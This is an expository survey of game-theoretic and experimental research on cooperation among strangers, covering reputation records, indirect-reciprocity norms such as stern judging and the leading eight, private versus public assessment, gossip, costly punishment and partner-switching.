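In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether cooperation emerges among anonymous strangers. Subjects earned 20 points each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the partner 0. On the scale used here, g and ℓ are both 1, as in the running example. After each round, the game continued with 90% probability.

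In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, some subjects kept the same partner throughout each game, and others changed partners at random after every round within a group of 6 or 14. Duffy and Ochs chose the payoffs so that contagion could sustain full cooperation in both group sizes. They also showed everyone the random number that decided whether the game continued. Subjects could have used this number to coordinate a return to cooperation, as Ellison suggested.

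Subjects started out similarly whether they played in fixed pairs or with random partners. With experience, cooperation became the norm in fixed pairs, while defection quickly became the norm among strangers. Some subjects in the random groups were willing to cooperate if others did, and some tried without success to coax the group out of defection. Cooperation broke down immediately when the experimenters switched a cooperative group from fixed pairs to random partners, and a group switched in the other direction soon began to cooperate.

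Duffy and Ochs found little evidence that strangers cooperated more in smaller groups or when they were told about a partner's past payoffs or actions. They also describe an earlier experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which information about partners strongly affected cooperation at first, but cooperation declined with experience no matter what information subjects received.

Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari got more encouraging results in 2009 with anonymous groups of only four and a 95% chance of another round after each one. Cooperation persisted even when subjects saw only what happened in their own matches. Subjects cooperated more when they could see the past actions of identifiable individuals, or pay to reduce a partner's earnings.

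Unconditional defectors may explain part of the difference. An estimated 30% of subjects always defected in the running example in Dreber and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, a subject's potential partners would include no unconditional defectors 34% of the time in a group of four, 17% in a group of six and 1% in a group of 14. But group size need not be the main reason, because the groups of four also had a higher continuation probability, which made cooperation more attractive.

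## What a record of past conduct must contain

Shared records can deter cheating among strangers, depending largely on what they contain. A first-order record, which lists only a player's own actions, does not distinguish cheating an honest partner from refusing to help a known cheat. If later partners punish both, players will prefer to keep cooperating with cheats, and cheats will lose nothing by cheating.

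The first models below assume that partners never meet again and know only each other's records.

### Records of a player's own actions

Let r be the reward for cooperating, the extra payoff a player can expect in later rounds if its record shows that it cooperated in this round instead of defecting. With first-order records, r is the same whatever the partner does in this round.

A player will cooperate with a cooperator only if r is at least g, the gain from cheating. It will defect on a defector only if r is at most ℓ, the immediate loss from cooperating with one. To do both, it needs

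g ≤ r ≤ ℓ.

With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, no reward satisfies this, because any reward large enough to make players cooperate with cooperators also makes them cooperate with cheats. With ℓ = 2, any reward between 1 and 2 works. In the running example, g and ℓ are both 1, so the reward must be exactly 1, which leaves players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Every donation game has the same problem, because g and ℓ are always equal.

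Clark and colleagues prove that if g is at least as large as ℓ, constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player would lose by departing from its plan at any point. When two players with identical records meet, they are in the same position, so they take the same action. If they cooperate, r must be greater than g and therefore greater than ℓ, so players with this record also cooperate with defectors. If they defect, r must be less than ℓ and therefore less than g, so players with this record defect against everyone. Either way, a player's action doesn't depend on its partner's record, so nobody gains from having a good record and everyone defects.

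Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, showed that cooperation is still possible if players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as in the belief-free equilibria for fixed pairs. In the running example with δ = 0.9, suppose everyone cooperates with partners who cooperated in the previous round, and cooperates 44% of the time with partners who defected. What players gain later from a record of cooperation then equals the payoff they give up by helping, so they are willing to follow the rule whatever their partner's record, and everyone cooperates in every round.

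Takahashi's equilibrium is as fragile as those for fixed pairs, and because its players are indifferent, they also have no reason to look at a partner's record. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result fails if looking up a partner's past has even an infinitesimal cost, although cooperation becomes possible again if players can also talk.

In 2018, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin studied a related model in which players see a sample of their partner's past actions and a few players always defect. Wolitzky reports that they, too, found Takahashi's indifferent equilibria fragile. They also constructed an equilibrium with nearly full cooperation in which completely patient players randomise, but it works only for some payoffs.

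### How errors narrow the range

If g is less than ℓ and the records contain no errors, patient players can sustain full cooperation in a strict equilibrium. Suppose g = 1 and ℓ = 2, and two players cooperate only if neither has ever defected. Under this rule, a clean record is worth δ/(1 − δ), which lies between g and ℓ if δ is between 1/2 and 2/3. The rule fails at δ = 0.9 because a clean record is then worth 9, so players would rather help a known cheat than have a defection on their own record.

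Takahashi avoids this by using Ellison's method of dividing the rounds into separate games. With five games played in rotation, each with its own records, the discount factor between rounds of the same game is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A clean record in one game is then worth about 1.4, which is within the required range.

If players sometimes make errors, everyone in a fixed population eventually acquires a bad record and cooperation ends. Clark and colleagues therefore consider a population in which players leave at random and are replaced by newcomers with blank records. They exclude equilibria in which two partners settle for one outcome when both would prefer another from which neither would want to deviate. When players stay for a long time and errors are rare, nearly everyone can cooperate only if g is less than ℓ and either g is less than 1 or ℓ is greater than g + g². Otherwise, constant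 defection is the only remaining equilibrium.

The table shows whether patient players can sustain cooperation with first-order records, given these requirements.

| g | ℓ | Suitable reward | Perfect records | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | None | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | Exactly 1 | No | No |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

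The extra condition comes from the mix of players in the population. Let p be the share who cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate, and s the share who cooperate with everyone. Clark and colleagues show that players have enough reason to protect their records only if

p + s(ℓ − g) > g.

If nobody cooperates unconditionally, p must exceed g, which is impossible when g is 1 or more. But s must stay below 1/(1 + g), because otherwise a player who always defected could earn at least 1 per round from the unconditional cooperators alone. If s is at this limit and everyone else reciprocates, the left side of the inequality equals ℓ/(1 + g), which exceeds g only if ℓ exceeds g + g².

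The unconditional cooperators in this equilibrium act out of self-interest. Each has used up its permitted number of defections, and one more on its record would turn other players against it for good. It therefore cooperates even with defectors, losing ℓ each time. This slows the growth in the number of permanent defectors, so the remaining players have fewer occasions to defect.

Simpler rules achieve less. In earlier work, Clark and colleagues studied players who tolerate a fixed number of defections and then stop cooperating with the offender, without dividing the rounds into separate games. Such players can sustain cooperation only if g is less than ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and the share of cooperation cannot exceed that same value, which is 75% when ℓ = 3.

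### Adding what the partner did

Second-order records solve the problem for every prisoner's dilemma. Under one such system, a player's record stays good only if each of its past matches ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two players with good records cooperate, and in all other matches both defect.

A player with a good record has to cooperate with another such player, since defecting on a cooperator would spoil its record. When it meets a player with a bad record, it defects because it expects the partner to defect. Mutual defection leaves its record good, whereas by cooperating it would lose both ℓ and its good record. A player with a bad record has no good record left to protect and always defects. The minimum δ that deters cheating is the same as for grim trigger in a fixed pair, but here it applies to strangers in a population of any size.

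The record need not show whether the partner had a good reputation. When a player with a good record follows the rule, the partner's action reveals this, because partners with good records cooperate with that player and others do not. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite had proved a similar result in 1995 with records that also take account of the partner's standing, which Clark and colleagues showed to be unnecessary.

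The rule is harsh on the victim of a cheat, who also loses their good record because the match ended in neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule could spare the victim and penalise only those who defect on a cooperator. Players would still refuse to help known cheats, since doing so would lower their own payoff by ℓ and bring no benefit. In other games, punishing a cheat may lower the punisher's own payoff, so the record has to show whether players carried out the punishment.

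Permanent bad records are also unsuitable when errors occur. Clark and colleagues let players regain a good record after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection. Suppose δ = 0.9 in the running example, and each player with a good record has a 5% chance per round of losing it by mistake. The shortest punishment that deters cheating is then two rounds. With that punishment, about 91% of players have a good record at any time, and both partners cooperate in about 83% of matches.

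Clark and colleagues give Airbnb as an example of a platform with some second-order information, because users can look up the feedback a potential partner has left about others. Such information matters less where only one side can cheat. If customers decide whether to buy and only the firm is tempted to do bad work, a count of the firm's bad jobs is enough, because customers who avoid a bad firm do nothing that others could mistake for cheating.

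A more detailed record can make cooperation harder to sustain. V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas analysed a market in which lenders see a borrower's last T loans. If a borrower's only default is T loans old, it will disappear from view after the next loan. That borrower has as much reason to repay as one with a clean record, so lenders have no reason to refuse. The punishment therefore lasts one loan less than intended. The same reasoning then applies to a default that is T − 1 loans old, and so on until no punishment is left and lending stops. Lending can resume if lenders see only whether there was any default among the last T loans, because they can no longer identify borrowers whose default is about to disappear.

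### Walking away

First-order records are enough if players can refuse a match instead of defecting in it. Suppose either player can exit, giving both players a payoff between 0 and 1. Nobody is tempted to exit when the partner is about to cooperate, because mutual cooperation pays more. Other players can therefore treat every exit as harmless and every defection as an offense, without knowing the circumstances.

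In the running example with an exit payoff of 0.2, suppose players exit whenever either partner has ever defected. A player who cheats gains 1 once and then gets 0.2 instead of 1 in every later round. This deters cheating if δ is at least 0.56. A higher exit payoff weakens the threat, so with a payoff of 0.9, δ has to be at least 0.91.

Clark and colleagues relate this result to a debate about the evolution of human cooperation. Some researchers argue that people must have social preferences, such as a wish to punish wrongdoers, because onlookers cannot easily distinguish a justified punishment from an offense. Others think people mostly just avoid cheats. The model partly supports both sides, because onlookers have this difficulty when defecting is the only way to punish, but not when people can walk away.

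### From image scoring to the leading eight

Evolutionary biologists studied the same problem using the one-sided donation game, in which onlookers judge the donor after each decision. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, under which helping improves a donor's reputation and refusing damages it, whoever the recipient is. Donors help recipients with good reputations and refuse the others.

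Image scoring, like other first-order records, damages a donor's reputation for refusing to help a bad recipient. Okada (2020) calls this the scoring dilemma in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*. If a good reputation is worth more than the cost of helping, donors prefer to help bad recipients too. But if everyone helps them, a good reputation brings no advantage.

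The usual remedy is a social norm that allows justified refusals. The recipient takes no action in this game, so onlookers have to consult the recipient's reputation to tell whether a refusal was justified. Biologists call norms that use the recipient's reputation second-order, and norms that also use the donor's previous reputation third-order. A second-order norm differs from a second-order record, which holds what partners did, not how others judged them.

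Simple standing and stern judging are two of the simplest norms that use the recipient's reputation. Under both, donors must help good recipients and may refuse bad ones. But if a donor helps a bad recipient, onlookers give the donor a good reputation under simple standing and a bad one under stern judging. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged in an evolutionary model with selection at more than one level.

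Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for all third-order norms that can sustain cooperation. There are 256 ways to judge donors and 16 ways to decide whom to help, which makes 4,096 combinations. They identified eight successful norms, now known as the leading eight. All eight have the following rules in common:

- Donors should help good recipients. Those who do get a good reputation, even if theirs was bad before, and those who refuse get a bad one.
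- Good donors should refuse bad recipients, and keep their good reputation when they do.

The middle columns of the next table give a donor's new reputation under each norm after meeting a bad recipient. The last column gives the prescribed action for a bad donor.

| Norm | Good donor refuses | Good donor helps | Bad donor helps | Bad donor refuses | Should a bad donor help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
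| Image scoring | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | No |
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Good | Bad | Yes |
| L2, consistent standing | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Yes |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Good | No |
| L4 | Good | Good | Bad | Good | No |
| L5 | Good | Bad | Good | Good | No |
| L6, stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | No |
| L7, staying | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | No |
| L8, judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | No |

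These norms require a lot of information. To judge a refusal, onlookers need to know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on how others judged the recipient's earlier actions, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that image scoring does not provide robust incentives and that models of standing are not robust to changes in what people know.

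### How much error the norms can tolerate

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives the conditions under which third-order norms are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare player who uses a different rule for deciding whom to help always earns less than the rest. The model assumes that everyone agrees on each player's reputation, which fails if people form separate opinions. Players play many rounds, are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each, and value future payoffs as much as present ones.

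The central quantity is the long-term value of having a good reputation rather than a bad one. Under simple standing or stern judging, it equals b, the benefit of being helped once. A player's reputation lasts until the player is next a donor, when onlookers assign a new one regardless of the old one. On average, the player is a recipient once before then, and receives b if its reputation is good and nothing if it is bad.

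A norm is stable if the following holds for every combination of donor and recipient reputations:

- Where donors should help, the increase in their chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the value of that reputation, is greater than c.
- Where they should refuse, it is less than c.

Image scoring cannot meet both conditions, because helping improves the donor's reputation equally whether the recipient is good or bad. At best, the product can equal c in both cases, which happens if onlookers forgive refusals with probability 1 − c/b, or half the time in the running example. Donors are then indifferent between helping and refusing, as in Takahashi's equilibrium. Every strategy earns the same payoff, so players who deviate gain nothing but are not driven out.

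Errors reduce the effect of helping on reputation. Let μ be the chance that onlookers assign the wrong reputation, μₑ the chance that a donor fails to help despite intending to, and ε the chance that onlookers mistake a refusal for help. Simple standing and stern judging are stable under exactly the same condition:

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

If all three error rates are 10%, b/c must be greater than about 1.54. The running example, with b/c = 2, can tolerate error rates of about 15% each, or a μ of just under 25% if there are no other errors.

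Stern judging often does best in evolutionary simulations, but this formula shows that it is not stable under a wider range of conditions than simple standing. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because it hurts deviators more. When they averaged over all 15 other ways of deciding whom to help, deviators fell further behind under stern judging.

The staying norm, L7, tolerates the most error of the leading eight norms. Under it, a donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation keeps the same reputation as before. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer, which makes a good one more valuable.

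Without errors, all of the leading eight are stable whenever b is greater than c. Another 16 norms sustain full cooperation only if b is greater than 2c, so they narrowly fail in the running example. Under these 16 norms, a bad donor regains a good reputation by refusing to help a good recipient. Someone with a bad reputation loses b but saves c, so a good reputation is worth only b − c.

A population will not necessarily adopt a cooperative norm just because the norm is stable. Constant defection is also stable, whatever rule onlookers use to judge donors, because a good reputation brings no benefit when everyone always defects.

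### Groups with mixed reputations

When several people share a project, nobody can help the good members without also helping the bad ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three drawn from a large population. Each player can pay 1 into a common pool, and the total is multiplied and split equally. If the multiplier is 2, each contribution returns only 2/3 to the player who made it, so each player gains by keeping the money, even though everyone does better if all contribute.

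With error rates of 2%, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations of norm and strategy that sustain some cooperation at a multiplier of 2, 250 at 1.5 and 128 at 1.1. These 128 all follow a principle the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both of the others have good reputations, and a good player doesn't contribute if exactly one of them is bad. The norms differ on what to do when both are bad, but this hardly matters because such groups are rare when most players cooperate. Groups of four showed a similar pattern.

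This strictness can make it hard to recover from a bad start. In the donation game, reputations settle at the same long-run level wherever they begin. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations have a second stable state in which almost everyone has a bad reputation. Under some of these norms, a player with a bad reputation can recover only by contributing in a group with at least one good member, and such groups become too rare when few players have good reputations. The second state arises only if onlookers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones. Occasional undeserved good reputations can therefore help a population escape general distrust, though they also make cheats harder to identify.

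### Do people respond to reputations?

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested image scoring in an experiment published in 2000. Their subjects decided whether to give money to other members of their group, knowing how generous each recipient had been to others. The design made it unlikely that recipients could return the favor. People who had given more often in earlier rounds received more often.

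This result does not show whether people excuse justified refusals, since both image scoring and standing predict it. Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2001 by secretly instructing one member of each group never to give. Under a standing norm, refusing to help this person should not damage anyone's reputation. The results fitted image scoring better, which suggests that people paid more attention to whether someone had given than to whom they had refused. Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behavior as largely consistent with the principles of the leading eight, but the evidence on justified punishment as mixed.

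In 2013, Erez Yoeli and colleagues examined whether people do more for others when their neighbours can see it. In their field experiment, 2,413 residents could volunteer for a utility company's program to prevent blackouts. Some sign-up sheets showed the volunteers' names, and others showed only a code. Making volunteers identifiable tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of a $25 payment. The experiment did not measure whether neighbours later treated volunteers better.

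van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether strangers reward a good record. They used an online community whose members provide services to each other free of charge, created new profiles that differed only in their history of providing services, and sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with a history of helping others.

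Showing people a partner's past does not always increase cooperation, however. Duffy and Ochs found that this information had little effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) likewise report in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* that it may not increase cooperation by itself. They estimate that some of their subjects always defected, and a partner's good record makes no difference to such people.

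## When observers disagree about who deserves help

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assume public assessment in their analysis of the leading eight, meaning that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. Under private assessment, each player keeps its own opinion of every other player. Two players who follow the same norm and see the same refusal may then judge it differently, because one thinks the recipient deserved help and the other does not.

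### How one mistake spreads

Suppose A, B and C follow stern judging and think well of each other until A misperceives one of B's actions and comes to regard B as bad. After that, everyone sees every action correctly. In each round, chance picks one player as the donor and another as the recipient, so six encounters are equally likely to come next:

| Donor → recipient | What the donor does | Result |
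|---|---|---|
| A → B | Refuses | B and C now regard A as bad |
| C → B | Helps | A now regards C as bad |
| B → A or B → C | Helps | A regards B as good again, and the disagreement ends |
| A → C or C → A | Helps | Nothing changes |

If A refuses to help B because A thinks B is bad, but B and C think B is good, they will refuse to help A in turn, and A will think badly of them for it. The group can end up permanently split, with A on one side and B and C on the other, each side seeing the other's refusals as unjustified. A also disapproves when B and C help each other, because A regards both as bad.

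Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that a group of N players under stern judging recovers from a single disagreement with probability 1 − 1/N. For the three players in this example, the probability is two thirds, and it falls to one third once A has refused B. Under public assessment, the mistake would do little harm because all three would regard B as bad and approve of A's refusal, and B would regain a good reputation by helping either of the others.

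A group of 50 recovers from a single disagreement 98% of the time, but recovery takes about 175 rounds on average. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations with 50 players, more than two new misperceptions occurred per round, so disagreements accumulated much faster than they disappeared.

Stern judging is especially vulnerable because an observer approves of a donor only if the two have the same opinion of the recipient. If each player independently misjudges 5% of the others, any two players disagree about 9.5% of recipients. Each player therefore soon thinks badly of about 9.5% of the others, then 17%, and so on until opinions are random. Half of all observers then think well of any given player, even one who always defects.

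### The leading eight with private opinions

In Hilbe and colleagues' model, the donor and the recipient always observe what the donor did, and every other player has a 90% chance of observing it. Each observer misperceives the action 5% of the time. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Players tend to imitate those with higher payoffs and occasionally try another strategy at random. Players in each simulation could use only three strategies: one of the leading eight, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

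The table shows how likely a group of 50 is to recover from a single disagreement, and how common each norm and unconditional defection were in the long run.

| Norm | Chance of recovery | Norm | Unconditional defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 100% | 30% | 66% |
| L2, consistent standing | 100% | 89% | 11% |
| L3, simple standing | 100% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | Almost 100% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
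| L5 | 100% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| L7, staying | Almost 100% | 24% | 70% |
| L8, judging | 98% | 50% | 50% |

Simple standing recovers from disagreements quickly but still loses to defection. Under L3 to L6, a bad player earns a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player, so defectors can improve their reputations by defecting on each other. In a population with equal numbers of all three strategies, players using these norms considered 31% to 50% of the unconditional defectors good. Judging survives half the time, but only because its followers come to regard everyone as bad and never help, which makes them indistinguishable from defectors.

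All of the leading eight sustain nearly full cooperation when assessment is public and errors are rare, but only L1, L2 and L7 sustained any when assessment was private. Consistent standing did best because bad players can regain a good reputation by helping, even if the recipient is also bad. But even when everyone used it and saw every action, players cooperated less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%.

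*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) accepts that stern judging and judging fail when people disagree. But it suggests that selection may sometimes favor judging, because real social networks often resemble factions that are friendly internally and hostile to each other.

### Why some agreement is necessary

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) proves that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if players' opinions are statistically independent. Suppose Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie's judgment of Alice depends on his opinion of Bob, which she can't infer from her own. She therefore gains nothing by treating good and bad recipients differently. She should help everyone if the reputation she earns is worth more than what she gives up by helping, and nobody if it is worth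 less.

Refusing to help can be risky even when many people see the same actions, so that their opinions are not independent. Suppose everyone follows simple standing, sees every action and rarely makes mistakes. If Alice thinks Bob is bad, the chance that Charlie agrees is only about half, because her opinion may well be the result of an error. If she refuses to help Bob, she saves c but loses future help worth b from anyone who thinks Bob is good, or b/2 on average. She should refuse only if b/c is below about 2. In the running example, refusing and helping are roughly equally good for her. At the ratio of 5 in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, she would do better to help everyone.

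Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about strict norms because they assumed different levels of agreement among observers. Strict norms such as stern judging did well in models with public assessment but failed in models with private assessment, where lenient norms did better. Murase and Hilbe reproduce both results by changing only how closely observers' opinions agree.

Their theorem does not rule out cooperation in equilibrium. The forgiving version of image scoring leaves donors indifferent between helping and refusing. It judges donors without considering the recipient's reputation, so it doesn't matter if observers disagree about that reputation. Nearly everyone can cooperate under this norm when errors are rare, but it is still not evolutionarily stable.

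Evolutionary models also compare only the strategies researchers include, whereas equilibrium theory considers every possible deviation. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed more strategies, they found that consistent standing could lose to rules that differed from it in one detail. Murase and Hilbe's analysis of correlated opinions allows any rule for deciding whom to help, but assumes that everyone judges others by the same norm.

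### Graded reputations and tolerance

A single mistake does less damage if reputations have more than two levels. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) studies players who give each other numerical scores and help only those whose scores reach a threshold. Suppose scores range from 0 to 5, each good or bad action changes them by one point, and players help anyone with at least 3. An observer who mistakes a good action for a bad one then lowers a perfect score to 4 but still helps that player, so the mistake does not lead to a refusal that others might misjudge.

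However, a player with a perfect score can also defect twice before anyone refuses to help it. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* shows the same trade-off for reputations that can take any value. The less these reputations respond to new behavior, the higher b/c must be for cooperation to be stable. Murase and Hilbe's argument also applies to graded scores. If opinions are independent, observers cannot distinguish a player who follows the norm from one who helps at random just as often.

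Players can also judge each other more tolerantly. The simulations in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) showed that private assessment makes cooperation less stable, but that players who discriminate by reputation can coexist with unconditional cooperators. Hilbe and colleagues found similar mixtures under L1 and L7, although unconditional defectors could still take over by chance. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether such mixtures can survive against a wider range of strategies.

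### Looking twice

In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) propose a form of tolerance that requires no communication. Under their rule, "look twice, forgive once", an observer judges two of a donor's actions and considers the donor good if at least one action was good.

Observers can reverse the spread of disagreement under stern judging by looking at two of a donor's actions and approving if at least one looks good. If each player misjudges 5% of the others, an observer will disapprove of 9.5% of a donor's actions, so judging by a single action almost doubles the number of misjudgments. But the chance of disapproving of two actions in a row is only 0.9%, so accepting either one reduces the number. Requiring both actions to look good would make matters worse, since at least one looks bad 18% of the time.

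Michel-Mata and colleagues simulated populations with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, in which 2% of attempts to help fail and observers misjudge 2% of actions. They found a stable equilibrium under both image scoring and stern judging, with a cooperation rate above 99.8%, which must refer to intended help because some attempts fail. Tolerant judgments based on several observations also sustained cooperation at ratios from 1.5 to 10 if errors were not too common, and when some players used image scoring and others stern judging. Stern judging can therefore sustain cooperation without shared opinions if observers judge by more than one action, contrary to what Hilbe and colleagues' results suggested.

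When players could choose how many actions to look at, they usually settled on the smallest number above one, even though information was free. Observers who look at more actions judge more accurately, so they forgive more of the occasional defections by less informed players, who can exploit this leniency.

Under stern judging, a few players who use the rule cannot invade a population of unconditional defectors, because too many of the defectors get good reputations. Players who help at random can invade a population in which everyone uses the rule, as Murase and Hilbe's argument implies. A mixture of tolerant and strict observers can resist the random helpers. This is consistent with the argument, which covers only populations with at most two strategies.

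### Gossip and shared verdicts

Gossip makes opinions more alike. In a model that Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin published in 2024, players form their own opinions and then copy each other's opinions about randomly chosen third parties. Murase and Hilbe use this model to calculate how much gossip stern judging needs. In the running example, with 2% errors, gossip has to remove about 27% of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce. Removing 11% is enough when b/c = 5.

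Cooperation is stable at the 27% threshold, but players help in only about 67% of encounters. If gossip removes 60% of the disagreement, they help in about 93%. The model assumes that players repeat their opinions honestly and lose no payoff by doing so. Gossip works by producing agreement, not by making individual opinions more accurate, because copying spreads mistaken opinions as readily as correct ones.

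A public institution can remove disagreement by announcing one verdict that everyone accepts. It need not be very accurate. If it assigns the wrong reputation 20% of the time, players still help in 80% of encounters. That error rate is within the limit Glynatsi and colleagues found for stern judging in the running example. When opinions were private, an error rate of 5% was enough to make reputations under stern judging meaningless.

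It is difficult to get everyone to accept the same verdict. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) assumes agreement only within groups, where one randomly chosen member judges an action and broadcasts the result to the rest. Murase and Hilbe suggest that opinions align more easily in small populations, which may limit the size of groups that can cooperate this way.

Shared opinions can also do harm. In *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how people should combine their own experience with others' opinions. According to a University of Zurich summary, relying on private information reduced polarization and invasions by defectors, but also limited cooperation. Populations became both stable and prosperous only when players focused on their friends and relied on past experience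 or friends' recommendations.

### Costly punishment when reputations are incomplete

Players could also respond to weak reputations by punishing players with bad ones more heavily. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) let donors give up α of their own payoff to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by β, instead of just refusing to help. Their model assumes public assessment, so players may lack information but never disagree about someone's reputation.

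When everyone shares the same opinion of a donor, failing to see some of its actions does not change the conditions for cooperation, as long as the donor keeps its old reputation after an unseen action. Each action is less likely to affect the donor's reputation, but the reputation lasts correspondingly longer. Under private assessment, the conditions do change, because rarer observations also make opinions less alike.

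Cooperation becomes harder if a recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown. Let q be the chance that it is known. Donors should treat unknown recipients as good, so a bad reputation costs its holder b only a fraction q of the time. Without punishment, cooperation requires qb > c, or q above 50% in the running example. With punishment, a bad reputation costs b + β, and the condition becomes

q(b + β) > max(c, α).

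If punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the target's by 4, q only has to exceed about 17%. When errors are rare, players hardly ever have to carry out the threat, so they lose almost nothing by maintaining it.

Kim and Murase compare this with other kinds of error:

| Problem | Required b/c | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Others miss the action, and the old reputation stays | Unchanged | Not needed |
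| The recipient's reputation is unknown | Higher | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Higher | Yes |
| The donor fails to help by accident | Higher | No |
| Observers assign the wrong reputation | Higher | No |

Punishment helps when some cheats escape notice, but it backfires when innocent players get bad reputations, because others then punish them. Suppose observers in the running example assign the wrong reputation 20% of the time. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player earns 0.8 on average if others refuse to help players with bad reputations. If others punish those players instead, with the payoffs given above, the average falls to −0.1, which is worse than the 0 a player earns when everyone defects.

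Disagreement also gives innocent players a bad reputation with some observers, so punishment may well backfire under private assessment too. Kim and Murase leave that case to future work.

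## New identities, departures and false reports

Records and gossip deter cheating only if a bad reputation follows the cheat and the reports behind it are honest. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) covers three threats: users who start again under a new name, users who create many identities at once, and users who give dishonest feedback or none. A cheat may not need a new name if it can leave its partner for someone who has not heard of it.

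### Leaving for a new partner

Wolitzky models relationships, such as jobs and business partnerships, that either partner can end after each round. If one leaves, both find new partners immediately. Nobody knows anything about a new partner's past. The discount factor δ is the chance that a pair stays in the game for another round, and newcomers replace those who drop out.

If new partners always cooperated, a player could cheat one after another and earn 1 + g in every round instead of 1. Players therefore cannot cooperate in every round in equilibrium. They will refrain from cheating only if an existing relationship is worth more to them than a new one.

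The simplest way to achieve this is for new partners to defect for T rounds and cooperate from then on, with each leaving if the other departs from this plan. Nobody gains by cooperating early, because the partner is still defecting. Nobody gains by leaving early either, because they would have to start the T rounds again with a new partner, so the only temptation is to cheat once cooperation has begun.

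A player in an established partnership expects 1 per round. A newcomer gets 0 for T rounds and 1 per round afterwards, so its payoff is δᵀ. (Wolitzky gives it as δᵀ⁺¹, which counts one round of waiting too many.) A player who cheats an established partner gets 1 + g now and becomes a newcomer in the next round. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ × δᵀ ≤ 1, or equivalently δᵀ⁺¹ ≤ δ − (1 − δ)g.

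With g = 1 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.9. One round of waiting is slightly too short, since 0.95² is 0.9025, but two rounds are enough, since 0.95³ is about 0.86. The table shows the shortest sufficient wait in the running example.

| δ | Rounds of waiting | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.98 |

The condition can also be written as δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ g, the same condition under which T rounds of mutual defection deter cheating in a fixed pair. Fixed partners defect only after an offense, but here every newcomer goes through the same rounds of defection without having done anything wrong.

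Some ways of making a fresh start unattractive reduce payoffs less. In 1997, Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod suggested that new partners could exchange gifts that are expensive to give but worth little to receive. Wedding rings are the standard example. If the gifts kept their value, a serial cheat could recover the cost of each gift it gave from the one it received. At δ = 0.95, a gift that costs 1.05 is enough to deter cheating in the running example, and a newcomer's payoff is then 0.95 instead of 0.90. In Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 model of the labor market, unemployment has the same effect because workers caught shirking lose a well-paid job and have to wait for another.

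Jan Eeckhout found in 2006 that new partners can use a visible trait with no bearing on payoffs, such as skin color, to decide how soon to start cooperating. This coordinates their moves and can make everyone better off than when each pair randomises independently, but it also segregates the population.

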